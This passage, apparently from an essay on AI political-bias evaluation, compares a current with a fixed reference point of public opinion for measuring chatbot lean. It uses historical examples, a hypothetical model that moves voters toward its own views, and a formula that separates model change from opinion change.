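After ten years the model's lean is about −0.6, and after twenty it is about −0.36. An evaluator who updated the reference point every year would report steady progress towards neutrality, although the model had not changed and the lean had shrunk only because the model had moved voters towards its own position.

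The 5% figure is invented, and nobody has shown that chatbots move a whole electorate. The experiment used deliberately slanted models and measured people's views shortly after they used them. Outside a laboratory, people also hear from friends, newspapers and rival chatbots, and some may react against a model they consider biased. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* raises the possibility that societies could drift towards the values of the most widely used AI systems, but does not present this as a finding.

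Researchers could look for such an effect by randomly assigning people to different chatbots for several months and surveying them before and after. Comparing people who already use a chatbot with people who don't would be less convincing, because the two groups probably differ in age, education and politics to begin with.

### Updating the reference point or fixing it

A reference point that follows current opinion lets a model describe the disagreements people have now. It also prevents past prejudice from defining neutrality, which would happen if a Swiss evaluator still used the electorate that rejected women's suffrage in 1959.

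But public opinion can also move towards extremism. The Nazi Party won 2.6% of the German vote in 1928 and 37.3% in July 1932. An evaluator who weighted parties by votes and updated the result after each election would have moved Germany's centre a long way towards the Nazis in four years. A model whose answers hadn't changed would have seemed to develop a left-wing bias. Updating the centre also rewards anyone who can shift public opinion. The Mackinac Center says it uses the Overton window to do this, and a developer's own model could have the same effect.

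A fixed reference point does not move with public opinion, which makes results from different years easier to compare. Its main weakness is that somebody has to choose the date. People who want Sweden to restrict refugee admissions would prefer the opinions of 1990, and people who want a more generous policy would prefer those of 2015. A fixed point can also become partisan without anyone intending it. An American evaluator who classed support for same-sex marriage as common ground between the parties in 2022, and kept that classification, would now be treating as uncontroversial a view that most Republicans reject.

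A developer can combine the two approaches by updating the range of ordinary political disagreement while keeping a fixed commitment to accurate evidence and basic rights. In Germany in 1932, a model built this way would have described the Nazis' programme accurately to anyone who asked, but it would not have treated equal citizenship for Jews as one side of a balanced debate. Deciding what belongs in the fixed part is difficult. If developers include too much, they can protect their own politics from any change in public opinion. A short list of rights is easier to defend than a full political programme, though some governments and citizens will reject even the short list.

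Evaluators who only measure lean don't have to choose. They can publish results against both a current and a fixed reference point, which makes it possible to separate two causes of change:

change in lean = change in the model − change in the reference point

Suppose a model's score moves from 4.5 to 4.0 in a new version, while the median voter moves from 5.5 to 4.5. The model's lean relative to the current median shrinks from −1 to −0.5, so it appears to have become more neutral. Measured against the original median of 5.5, its lean has grown from −1 to −1.5. Both results are correct because the model moved left but the voters moved further.

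The current reference point also should not change with every poll. In four Gallup surveys between May 2011 and November 2012, support for same-sex marriage was 53%, 48%, 50% and 53%. A developer who followed each survey would have treated support as the majority view, then as one side of a tie, then as the majority view again, although random error could explain most of the movement. The four surveys average 51%, and an average over several years would be a safer basis for changing a model.
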